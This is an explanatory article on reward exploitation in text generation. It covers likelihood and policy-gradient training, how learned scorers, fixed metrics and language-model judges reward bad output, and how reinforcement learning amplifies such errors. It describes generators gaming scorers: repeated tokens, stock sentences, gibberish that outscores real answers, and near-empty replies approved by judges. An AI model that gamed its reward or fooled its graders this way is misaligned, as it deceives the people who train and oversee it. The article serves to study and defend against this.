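# Reward exploitation in text generation and the likelihood term that limits it

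## Training a text generator on likelihood and on reward

A text generator is a model that writes text such as headlines, summaries and answers. Developers can train it to raise the score that a second model, the scorer, gives its output. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Clickbait?*, report that a headline generator trained this way produced a Chinese headline ending in the nonsense "this message message pity introduction", and that the scorer gave this headline 0.99996 out of 1.

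That result involves two training methods. One trains the generator to imitate text written by people, and the other trains it to produce text that scores highly. Most systems apply the second method to a generator already trained with the first.

### Writing one token at a time

A generator builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "learning", which may be a single token in a vocabulary but is more often split into "learn" and "-ing". At each step the generator takes in the text so far and any source material, such as the article it is writing a headline for, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It adds one token to the end of the text and repeats the process until it selects a special end token. It can select the most probable token every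 time, which is called greedy selection, or draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, which is called sampling.

This is autoregressive generation. The probability of a whole text $y$ given a source $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

*Neural Language Generation*, a survey by Gârbacea and Mei (2020), sets out how translation, summarisation and dialogue all fit this formula, with only the source $x$ changing between tasks.

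Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the generator so that human-written reference texts become more probable. With $y^*$ for the reference, the loss is

$$L_{\text{ML}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}, x)$$

Some papers divide the loss by the length $T$, which makes no real difference. Suppose the reference headline is "rain delays match", and the generator gives its three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which add up to a loss of 2.30. This equals −ln 0.1, where 0.1 is the probability of the whole headline. Over half the loss comes from "delays", which also gets the largest correction. The gradient on the network's raw score for a token is the predicted probability minus the target, which for "delays" is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. A training step raises the score for "delays" and lowers the score for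 each rival word in proportion to its probability. If the probability of "delays" rises to 0.5 and the other two stay the same, the loss falls to 1.61.

The trainer computes the probability of "match" given the preceding words "rain delays", even though the generator gave "delays" only one chance in four. This method, called teacher forcing, takes the context at every position from the reference text, whatever the generator would have written. It takes little compute because every token of every reference text yields a training signal without the generator having to produce any text. Large language models use the same loss in pretraining, on more than 15 trillion tokens in the case of Llama 3, and in the supervised fine-tuning on example answers that usually comes next.

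### Why researchers turned to reward

Teacher forcing trains a generator to continue human text, but in use the generator continues its own. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named this mismatch exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. An odd token creates a context that the training data may not have covered, which makes the next token more likely to be odd too, so errors could accumulate.

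Researchers disagree about how much these errors accumulate. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, used a bound from imitation learning. If the generator makes an average error of $\epsilon$ per token on human contexts, its total excess error over $T$ tokens of its own writing lies between $T\epsilon$, if errors don't accumulate, and $T^2\epsilon$ in the worst case. They tested a small GPT-2 model on 20,000 prompts, with texts of up to 512 tokens, and found that error grew close to quadratically with length. Greedy output had 61% more error than the no-accumulation bound, and plain sampling had 39% more.

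He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that a language model mostly recovers from flaws in the text it is continuing. They gave a model either a real Wikipedia passage or one it had generated, and compared the continuations. On several automatic measures of quality and diversity, the real passages helped by less than 1%, and this advantage barely grew as the passages lengthened from 20 to 60 words. Even compared with a real passage whose words had been shuffled, an intact one raised the continuation's BLEU score by only 6 to 10%.

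Some of this disagreement probably comes from differences in set-up. He and colleagues sampled throughout, whereas Arora and colleagues found their larger errors with greedy and similar search methods, which are prone to repetition. They also judged each next token against a fine-tuned GPT-2, which may be unreliable in unusual contexts. For text as short as a headline, exposure bias looks like a weaker reason to abandon likelihood training than it seemed in the early papers.

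The mismatch has not gone away, though. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which a language model's mistakes early in a long task lead to more mistakes later, and shows that removing old turns from the context lets the model keep going for longer. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect does not depend on model size but disappears when the model can reason before it answers. The same mismatch motivates on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model corrects a weaker one on text the weaker one wrote. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the recent models whose developers use this method.

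The second reason for turning to reward, which has held up better than the first, is that likelihood measures token-by-token agreement with one particular text, and that is often not what people want. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, point out that an article has many valid summaries that differ in wording and sentence order, while the likelihood loss credits only the one in the data. In the example above, "match delayed by rain" would be a good headline, but training on "rain delays match" does not reward it as a whole. The loss also has no term for being sensational, polite or coherent over several paragraphs, so a generator learns these qualities only to the extent that the reference texts have them. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that imitation updates the model per token, while reward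 scores the complete response.

### Policy gradient, step by step

Reinforcement learning replaces the reference text with a number. The aim is to maximise the expected reward $J = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, r(y)$, where $r(y)$ is the score of text $y$. Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so the method relies on an identity, $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$, which turns the gradient into an average over the generator's own samples:

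$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\, r(y)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x)\, \right]$$

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the main methods now in use for language models from this one expression. In its basic form, known as REINFORCE, a training step goes like this:

1. The generator samples a text $y^s$, say "rain stops play".
2. The scorer returns one number for the whole text, say 0.9.
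3. The trainer subtracts a baseline $b$, an estimate of what the generator usually earns. If $b$ is 0.6, the difference is +0.3.
4. The trainer multiplies the gradient of $\log p(y^s \mid x)$ by that difference and updates the generator, which makes "rain stops play" more probable.

Had the sample been "rain rain match" with a score of 0.2, the difference would have been −0.4 and the update would have made that text less probable. As a loss for a single sample,

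$$L_{\text{RL}} = -\,(r(y^s) - b) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y^s_t \mid y^s_1, \dots, y^s_{t-1}, x)$$

As Ranzato and colleagues point out, this formula is almost the same as the one for $L_{\text{ML}}$, except that the sampled word replaces the reference word and the update has a weight that can be negative. The generator therefore learns from its own text, and the score alone determines whether it moves towards that text or away from it.

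The baseline reduces noise in the gradient estimate without changing its average. Since the probabilities of all texts sum to 1, the expected value of $b\,\nabla \log p$ is $b\,\nabla 1 = 0$, provided that $b$ does not depend on the sampled text. If all scores lie between 0 and 1 and there is no baseline, each update pushes up the probability of the sampled text, even when the text is bad. Good texts become more likely than bad ones only because they get larger updates over many samples.

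In either case, every word in the text receives the same credit. All three words of "rain stops play" receive +0.3, though perhaps only "stops" was responsible for it. But the method doesn't need the derivative of the reward, so the reward can come from anything that produces a number, such as a counting rule, a classifier or human ratings.

Training on reward needs a decent starting point. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10^{40}$ possible ten-word texts, and a generator that starts from random settings will practically never produce one worth rewarding. Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time. They trained on likelihood first, then applied REINFORCE to the last two or three words of each sentence and gradually extended it to the rest. This raised the ROUGE-2 score in summarisation from 13.0 to 16.2 and the BLEU score in translation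 from 17.7 to 20.7. Both metrics count overlap with a reference text. But a summariser trained to raise ROUGE scored 5.8 on BLEU, below the 8.2 of the summariser trained on likelihood alone.

The choice of baseline has its own history. Ranzato and colleagues trained a small additional model to predict the reward, and so did Xu and colleagues. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, found a way to do without it. For each input the generator also writes its greedy output $\hat{y}$, and the score of that output serves as the baseline:

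$$L_{\text{SC}} = -\,(r(y^s) - r(\hat{y})) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y^s_t \mid y^s_1, \dots, y^s_{t-1}, x)$$

Self-critical training makes a sample more probable only if it scores higher than the generator's default output. On a standard image-captioning benchmark, this raised the best score on CIDEr, another overlap metric, from 104.9 to 114.7. Paulus and colleagues used the self-critical loss for summarisation and kept the likelihood loss in the objective. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, later got better results by replacing the default output's score with a different baseline, which took no extra computation.

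Current methods for language models tend to compare each sample's score with the scores of other samples written for the same prompt. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) subtracts a baseline equal to the average score of the other samples. In a group scoring 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, the first sample gets 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) subtracts the average of the whole group and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

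### Where the reward comes from

The oldest rewards for text are fixed metrics that compare the output with a reference. BLEU, from machine translation, measures the share of the output's short word sequences (usually up to four words) that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for brevity. ROUGE, from summarisation, also counts such overlaps, and its ROUGE-2 version measures the share of the reference's adjacent word pairs that occur in the output. Neither has parameters to learn, but both are crude and need a reference text for every input. For example, the output "match delayed by rain" contains two of the three words in the reference "rain delays match" but none of its word pairs, so its ROUGE-2 score is zero. Bosselut, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2018) object in *Discourse-Aware Neural Rewards for Coherent Text Generation* that such counts miss the coherence of a longer text.

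A learned scorer is a model trained on data that serve as a proxy for the quality people want. Learned scorers differ mostly in where those data come from.

A classifier learns from text labelled with one of two classes. Xu and colleagues avoided labelling by hand by treating headlines that had drawn many comments on a Chinese news site as sensational, and headlines written by a summarisation model as not sensational. Bosselut and colleagues needed no labels. They trained a network on about 110,000 cooking recipes to represent a recipe in its proper order differently from the same recipe reversed, then rewarded generated recipes for resembling the reference in its proper order more than the reversed reference. Their scorer is something of a hybrid, because it is learned but still needs a reference for each input.

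A discriminator is a classifier that separates human text from machine text. Its training data take little effort to collect, since the human text comes from the reference corpus and the machine text comes from the generator. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes SeqGAN, which combines such a discriminator with policy gradient. Developers usually alternate between training the generator and the discriminator, so the discriminator keeps getting examples of the generator's latest output.

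Models of human preference are the standard scorers in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that turned language models into chat assistants. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The scorer then learns to give the preferred answer $y_w$ a higher number than the rejected answer $y_l$, by minimising

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

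where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean a predicted 50% chance that a person prefers $y_w$, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. Only the difference enters the loss. Adding 100 to every score for a prompt would fit the comparisons just as well, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. In the usual recipe, which Zeng and colleagues lay out, policy gradient then raises this score while a KL penalty charges the generator for drifting from its starting point.

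The newest kind of scorer is a language model used as a judge. It reads the prompt and one or two answers, often with a written list of criteria, and either grades an answer or chooses between two. A judge may need no training data for the particular task because its ability to grade comes from its general training, though developers also fine-tune models for judging.

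## Why a learned scorer gives high marks to bad text

Developers usually test a scorer on held-out data, which are labelled texts left out of its training. High accuracy on this test means that the scorer agrees with the labels on texts like those in the dataset. It is weak evidence that the scorer will judge a generator's texts correctly during reinforcement learning, because the held-out texts come from the same source as the training data, while the generator writes its own texts and keeps changing what it writes in response to the scores.

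Suppose one text in 2,000 in the dataset has some odd feature, and the scorer wrongly approves every such text. This lowers its accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. But if the generator then learns to put the feature into 85% of its output, the scorer will be wrong about at least 85% of the texts it grades. The figures differ because accuracy is averaged over the dataset, while reward is averaged over the generator's own samples. The direction of an error also matters. If a good text gets a low score, the generator misses one way of doing well, but if a bad text gets a high score, training pulls the generator towards it.

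Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between a text's true value and its score the proxy gap:

$$\Delta(x, y) = r^*(x, y) - \tilde{r}(x, y)$$

$r^*$ is what the developers want, and $\tilde{r}$ is the reward they can compute. One argument is that strong optimisation moves the generator towards outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality. The argument applies to scorers trained on human preferences, language-model judges and programs that check answers, since all of these reduce a complicated aim to a single number.

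### Three Sudoku experiments

In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022), Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues trace high scores for bad text to three causes: annotators mislabel a group of examples, the dataset contains an accidental correlation, or the dataset lacks some kinds of text. They built a Sudoku experiment for each cause and also found the last two in real translation and summarisation tasks.

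A completed Sudoku grid, read row by row, is a text of 81 digits. The generator receives the first 36 to 80 digits and has to write the rest so that no digit repeats in any row, column or 3×3 block. The scorer is a small classifier that estimates the probability that the grid is valid, and this estimate is the reward. Unlike real text, Sudoku makes it easy for the researchers to check with a simple program whether any output is truly valid, and to plant a known flaw in the data.

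All the runs started from a generator trained on likelihood and used a KL penalty, so the penalty did not rule out exploitation. In the Sudoku runs, however, Pang and colleagues chose the penalty strength that gave the highest reward on validation data, which favours exploitation. They note that a stronger penalty may lower the reward while raising true quality.

The mislabelling experiment used a million grids, half labelled valid and half labelled invalid. Of those labelled valid, 500 (0.05% of the dataset) were actually invalid, and these were the only grids in the dataset that ended in 7. The design imitates a systematic human error, such as annotators misjudging every text on some rare topic.

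The scorer reached 99.3% accuracy on held-out grids, but it also approved all 1,000 full-length invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers tried. The held-out data could hardly have exposed this fault because they contained the same mistake. About 25 of the 50,000 test grids would have ended in 7, all labeled "valid", so the scorer's faulty rule counted as correct on every one.

During reinforcement learning, the average reward rose above 0.8, and the share of outputs ending in 7 rose to around 85%, although only 0.1% of the correct continuations end in 7. A reward of 0.85 should mean that about 85% of the grids are valid, but the true share stayed below 15% throughout training.

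A generator trained only on likelihood, using the same half million "valid" grids with the 500 bad ones included, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time. The bad grids did little harm there because they carried only a thousandth of the total weight. They ruined training against the scorer because the scorer had learned from them a rule that covered every grid ending in 7, and the generator could exploit that rule in any number of grids. Real data are seldom this clean. Some grids ending in 7 would normally have correct labels, which would contradict the rule.

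The second experiment had no labelling mistakes. The dataset held 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 random invalid ones. The last nine digits of a grid form its bottom row, so in a valid grid they never repeat. In 99.9% of the invalid grids, a digit repeated there, because nine random digits are all different with a probability of only $9!/9^9$, or about 0.0009. A scorer that checked only the bottom row would therefore be right about 99.95% of the time on this dataset, slightly more often than the actual scorer, which was right 99.9% of the time.

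In the first 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning, the generator wrote 133,283 grids with no repeat in the last nine digits. Of these, 92.8% were invalid. The scorer gave the invalid grids an average score of 0.983, barely below the 0.999 it gave the valid ones. A generator already trained on valid grids presumably makes subtler mistakes than a random process, and the dataset contained very few subtle mistakes for the scorer to learn from. The scorer's accuracy was high mainly because the invalid grids in the dataset were easy to spot.

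In the third experiment, every grid in the scorer's training data ended in 1, so grids with other endings were off-support. The scorer was 96.5% accurate on held-out grids, which also ended in 1. It approved one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids with other endings. During reinforcement learning, the reward again rose above 0.8, while fewer than 10% of the outputs were valid.

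### The same faults in translation and summarisation

For Chinese-to-English translation, Pang and colleagues used a dataset in which expert annotators had marked the most serious errors in each translation, up to a limit of five. They trained a scorer to predict whether each token lay outside all the marked errors, and used the prediction as that token's reward.

Experts had left 98.3% of the ellipses in the dataset unmarked, because an ellipsis is rarely what is wrong with a translation. The scorer therefore treated "..." as a safe token almost anywhere. As training went on, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose to more than three quarters. In other runs, the generator overused other safe tokens. The word "conduct" made up only 0.01% of the dataset's tokens, about 95% of them unmarked, and the generator began to insert it into sentences where it made no sense. A sentence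 about countries reporting the spread of the Zika virus became "the 66 countries and regions have been able to conduct the evidence", followed by similar text. In another run, the generator overused "in accordance with".

BLEU never rose above 21.0 in these runs, compared with 23.1 for the translator trained on likelihood. The KL penalty's coefficient was 0.1, a hundred times the value in one well-known project on training chat assistants, though coefficients aren't strictly comparable between rewards with different scales. Pang and colleagues suspect that banning particular words would not help much, because the generator would learn to use others, possibly harder to notice.

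The summarisation task was to write a summary that is faithful to every article in a group. The scorer was a faithfulness classifier with 79% accuracy on development data, and the shortest summary in its training data had seven tokens. After reinforcement learning, over 90% of the generator's summaries had two tokens or fewer. Such a summary contains almost nothing that could be unfaithful, so a high faithfulness score was arguably correct. The training data had no examples to establish that a summary must also convey the articles' content.

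The last case uses BLEURT, a neural network trained on human ratings of translations to score an output by comparing it with a reference. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in its training data had more than 40% repetition, measured as the share of three-token sequences that had already occurred in the same text. Only 0.01% were longer than 180 tokens.

Pang and colleagues trained a German-to-English translator on BLEURT and examined its translations of long source texts. Translations with over 40% repetition had an average BLEURT score of 42.7, almost the same as the 42.3 for those with under 20%. During training, the translations of long texts became more repetitive while their scores rose, and a stronger KL penalty did not remove the repetition. BLEURT on the whole test set rose from 63.9 to 65.5, which would normally count as a success, so the fault was visible only when the long texts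 were examined separately.

Pang and colleagues present these results as proof that exploitation can happen with reasonable settings, but they do not estimate how often it does. Their models were small and specialised.

### Is a fixed metric safer?

A classifier like the one Xu and colleagues used for headlines has nothing to compare a text against, whereas ROUGE's reference limits what can score well. The usual version of ROUGE divides the overlap between output $s$ and reference $s^*$ by their combined length:

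$$\text{ROUGE-}n = \frac{2\,\lvert b_n(s) \cap b_n(s^*)\rvert}{\lvert b_n(s)\rvert + \lvert b_n(s^*)\rvert}$$

where $b_n$ is the collection of all $n$-word sequences in a text, with repeats counted. "Message message" earns nothing under this formula unless the reference contains those words, and every irrelevant word increases the denominator. This is the case for thinking a learned scorer more fragile.

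However, the formula has obvious gaps. With "rain delays match" as the reference, the output "match delays rain" gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score of 1 because ROUGE-1 ignores word order, though its ROUGE-2 score is 0.

Mu and Lim (2022), in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, deliberately exploited such gaps. They trained a model to predict which words of a news article would appear in the reference summary, then joined fragments of the article that contained those words. The results included sentences such as "Pietersen scored 170 for Surrey in The." On 11,490 articles, these broken summaries scored higher than the best of six well-known summarisation systems on ROUGE-1 (48.2 vs. 46.7) and on ROUGE-L, which rewards words in the same order as in the reference (45.4 vs. 43.5). They scored lower on ROUGE-2 (19.8 vs. 22.2).

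A generator can earn a high ROUGE score with text that nobody would want to read, but the text still has to contain the right words about the right subject. Anyone can also tell in advance from the formula that ROUGE-1 will not penalise bad grammar. Mu and Lim found a different failure in BERTScore, which compares output and reference through the internal representations of a pretrained language model. When the summary was a single full stop, it averaged about 89.2 on BERTScore, above the best summarisation system's 88.9, although its ROUGE score was zero.

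BERTScore uses a reference, so having one is evidently not enough to stop a scorer from rewarding bad text. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) report a more extreme case in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*. They took translation models trained on likelihood and trained them further on one metric at a time, using a relative of policy gradient that compares a set of candidate translations for each sentence. With BLEURT as the reward, the English-to-German model collapsed into a few stock sentences praising a hotel's location and staff. It translated 689 of the 3,003 test sentences as one of these, and another 386 as a nearly identical one. BLEURT rose by 15%, while BLEU fell to zero. The stock sentence scored 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against a wish for sunshine.

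Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation training data, which would explain why the translator readily produced such sentences. BLEURT's own training data were derived partly from similar texts, and the researchers suspect that this explains the high scores.

Training on BLEU caused no collapse in any of the six translation directions that Yan and colleagues tested. This is only limited evidence in favour of fixed metrics, because the researchers had already chosen the starting translators for their BLEU scores, and further training on BLEU hardly changed them. The English-to-German translator did not improve, so that case did not really test whether BLEU holds up under optimisation. Not every learned metric failed, either. COMET and UniTE, two others that use a reference, lowered BLEU when used as the reward but did not lead to stock sentences. However, Yan and colleagues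 warn that metrics may share faults that comparing them cannot reveal.

BLEU can fall even when translations improve. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021), training on BLEURT lowered BLEU on all three main datasets. The researchers read a sample of translations whose BLEURT had risen and whose BLEU had fallen, and found that some had better word order or more complete content. They also found pairs of translations that were similar in quality but had very different BLEURT scores, apparently because of rare words.

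Together, these results support a weaker claim than the one about references. Word-for-word comparison restricts the content of a high-scoring text but not its grammar. A learned comparison with a reference gives less protection, and the amount depends on the metric. A classifier with no reference has only its training to tie its scores to the subject.

### Current reward models

All the scorers discussed so far are small by present standards, and larger ones with better training data might not share these faults. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested three reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters, that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a public benchmark for scorers.

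Their method uses reinforcement learning to search for errors, rewarding a generator for answers that the target scorer rates highly and a second scorer rates poorly. Strong disagreement suggests that the answer lies outside the training distribution of at least one scorer. An attack succeeds if the target prefers the generated answer to an ordinary one but a judge prefers the ordinary one. With human judges, the success rates were 100%, 83% and 79%.

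Each scorer had its own weakness. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to answers without punctuation. Bad texts that scored highly with one scorer mostly did not with the others, so these weaknesses look like accidents of each model's training rather than a general property of bad text.

Bukharin and colleagues also tried ordinary reinforcement learning on each scorer, running it for three times as many steps as gave the best results. Human judges found that this fooled the scorers in only 18 to 24% of cases. In a related test that used a reward model in place of human judges, such over-trained generators often still wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Ordinary training therefore does not necessarily find the scorers' worst errors.

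Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used text further from natural language. They put a fixed scrambling step between the generator and the scorer that turned the generator's output into a jumble of word fragments, code and several languages. They then trained the generator on the score alone, with no KL penalty. The scorer was an 8-billion-parameter reward model that had ranked first on RewardBench 2.

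This reward model gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.5. Gibberish from the two versions of the attack averaged 33.6 and 43.8, and outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt 97.6% and 100% of the time. Under the preference formula for reward models, the second version's 26-point lead corresponds to a chance of about one in 260 billion that a person would prefer GPT-5's answer. A second reward model, built on a different language model, failed in the same way but by smaller margins.

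Random gibberish averaged −3.4, and none of it scored above its GPT-5 counterpart. The scrambled texts from before training averaged −18. When the researchers cut off the final eighth of one group of successful texts, the score fell from above 30 to about 7. High-scoring gibberish therefore seems to be very rare. In the third Sudoku experiment, by contrast, the scorer approved most off-support grids without any search, perhaps because those grids looked so much like its training data. Scores for unfamiliar text are unreliable rather than generally high, and an optimiser only has to find the exceptions that score well.

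Because of the scrambling step, these results may not carry over to normal training. An ordinary generator starts from fluent language and would have to move away from it step by step to reach such texts, usually against a KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues have shown that a top-ranked scorer contains enormous errors and that reinforcement learning can find them from scores alone, but not that a normal training run would find them.

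### Language models as judges

A language-model judge can also give high marks to bad text, even though it can understand the question and, in mathematics, often has the correct answer to compare with. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) began the study in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* after a training run with such a judge collapsed. The generator's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens that announced a solution without giving one, and the judge had been marking them correct.

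The researchers then gave various judges ten near-empty responses, each just punctuation or an opening phrase, on five sets of reasoning questions. The judges always had the reference answer. The table shows how often they approved these responses and how well they agreed with human graders on ordinary ones. The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

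| Judge | Agreement with people | Approval of near-empty responses, average | Highest rate for one response on one question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |

The larger Qwen judge agrees with people more closely than the smaller one, but it approves near-empty responses five times as often. Ordinary responses almost never consist of a lone colon, so measuring agreement with people on those responses could not have revealed the problem. Zhao and colleagues largely removed it by training judges on examples of empty openings.

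These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and some newer ones do better. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested judges on 14 types of worthless answer to mathematics problems. Qwen3.8-27B approved each type on at most 1.5% of problems, and a small model built for checking answers stayed below 0.5%. But Qwen3.6-35B, from the same family and year as Qwen3.8-27B, approved one single-character answer on 84.7% of problems while rejecting almost everything else. A spot check with a few bad answers could easily have missed this flaw.

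Lyu and colleagues also tested whether a judge's accuracy predicts exploitation. They trained a small generator against four judges and recorded which worthless answers it came to exploit. Ranking the judges from least to most accurate to predict exploitation gave an AUROC of 0.379. AUROC is the probability that a ranking places an exploited case above an unexploited one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Here the more accurate judges tended to be the ones exploited, but four judges are too few to show that accuracy is harmful. A cleaner comparison uses two closely related judges and the same starting generators. The judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and the one with 93.3% accuracy in only one.

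Exposure, the paper's term for the rate at which the generator produces a type of answer multiplied by the rate at which the judge approves it, was a much better predictor. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the generator first exploited the type with the highest exposure. The judge's approval rate alone identified that type in 6 of those runs.

A badly flawed judge can do no damage for a while if the generator rarely produces the answers that the judge wrongly approves. Without special preparation, the generator gave answers of the 14 types only 19 times in 174,760 responses. At 256 responses per training step, even a judge that approved all of them would have rewarded such an answer only about once every 36 steps, and the unprepared generator did not exploit the judge in 300 steps. To study exploitation, the researchers had to plant worthless answers in the generator's fine-tuning data.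 Their experiments cover one small generator and one kind of problem, and Zhao and colleagues, whose training run collapsed, mention no such planting. How much harm a scorer's error does therefore depends partly on the generator and on how quickly training makes a rare mistake common.

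## How policy gradient turns scorer errors into unreadable text

A generator that starts from likelihood training mostly writes ordinary text, and it may produce an overrated text only once in thousands of samples. Policy gradient can still make such texts the bulk of its output by repeating a short cycle:

1. The generator happens to sample a text that the scorer overrates.
2. The score is above the baseline, so the trainer makes that text more probable.
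3. The generator samples the text more often, and the trainer keeps raising its probability.
4. As the text spreads, the generator's average score rises, and the baseline rises with it. A headline scoring 0.6 gets a positive update while the average is 0.4, but a negative one once the average reaches 0.7.

From then on, training lowers the probability of decent text that it would have encouraged at the start. This cycle only requires an overrated text to turn up often enough for the updates to accumulate, not a deliberate search for flaws.

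Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this kind of change with a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. Let $s(y)$ measure some property of a text, such as whether it contains a certain phrase, and let $T$ be the average of $s$ over the generator's output. A training step multiplies the probability of each text by some factor $\omega(y)$. Since the probabilities still sum to 1 afterwards, these factors average 1 over the old output, and so

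$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

A property becomes more common if the texts that have it tend to gain probability. If none of the generator's texts have it, the covariance between having the property and gaining probability is zero, so the property cannot spread.

Under the formula, a property can become more common without causing the high score. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for being correct. In a separate test, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion if the training suggestions had been right at least half the time, but not if they had been right 10% or 25% of the time. Random suggestions would be right 25% of the time with four options, so the habit spread only where following the suggestion tended to coincide with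 a correct answer. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### A worked example

The Price equation is a kind of bookkeeping. It takes the new probabilities as an input, so it cannot forecast them. A forecast needs a specific update rule, and the easiest one to calculate with is natural policy gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient according to how strongly the parameters affect the output probabilities. If the generator could set the probability of each text separately, the update, as *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) gives it, would be

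$$p_{k+1}(y) = \frac{p_k(y)\, e^{\eta A_k(y)}}{Z_k}$$

Here $A_k(y)$ is the text's advantage (its score minus the generator's current average), $\eta$ is the step size, and $Z_k$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out that this update is the same as multiplicative weights, a classical method for learning from repeated choices.

Suppose one bad text scores 0.9, every other text scores 0.4, and the generator initially writes the bad text 0.1% of the time. Dividing the update for the bad text by the update for the rest cancels both $Z_k$ and the average score. With a step size of 1, each step multiplies the odds of the bad text by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. The odds start at 1 to 999 and become even after $\ln 999 / 0.5 \approx 13.8$ steps.

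| Step | Share of output that is the bad text | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.40 |
| 7 | 3.2% | 0.42 |
| 14 | 52% | 0.66 |
| 21 | 97% | 0.89 |

In the first seven steps, the bad text becomes over 30 times as common, but the average reward barely changes. By the time the reward curve is clearly rising, the bad text already makes up a large part of the output.

Plain REINFORCE starts much more slowly than natural policy gradient. Its average update to a text's raw score is the text's advantage multiplied by its probability, because the trainer can only reinforce texts that the generator has sampled. Natural policy gradient cancels the probability factor. With only two possible texts and a step size of 1, REINFORCE would take about 1,000 steps to raise the bad one's probability from 0.1% to 50%. The rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 500 of those steps, and the rise from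 10% to 50% only 14.

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation somewhat shortens this slow start. If one of 16 samples is the bad text, its advantage is about 3.9, compared with 1 for each bad text if there are eight. The division also removes the size of the lead, so a text that scores 0.05 above 15 equally scored samples gets the same 3.9 as one that scores 0.5 above them. A small scoring error can therefore have as much effect as a large one if the other scores in the group are close together.

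These figures are illustrations. A real generator has no separate setting for each text, its trainer has to estimate advantages from noisy samples, and step sizes are not comparable between methods. But a long quiet period followed by a rapid rise does occur in practice. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the company DeepSeek. The word "wait", which the model used when rechecking its work, was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent in bursts after step 8,000. This was a useful habit rather than an exploit, and the timing has another possible explanation, since DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200.

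### Finding an exploit piece by piece

*Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that the multiplicative update preserves the support of the current generator, so a text with zero probability stays at zero. Language models hardly ever assign a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the limit is what they sample. At 512 samples per step, a text with a probability of one in a million is sampled about once every 2,000 steps.

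A text that the generator never samples gives no gradient of its own. Soubki and colleagues trained a toy generator that stores a separate raw score for each possible answer. Under their GRPO update, the raw score of an unsampled answer doesn't change, because the advantages within a group sum to zero.

This protects generators less well than it would if they worked like that table, because they compute all their probabilities with the same parameters, one token at a time. An update for one text therefore also changes the probabilities of texts that share its words or structure, so the generator can arrive at an exploit without having sampled all of it.

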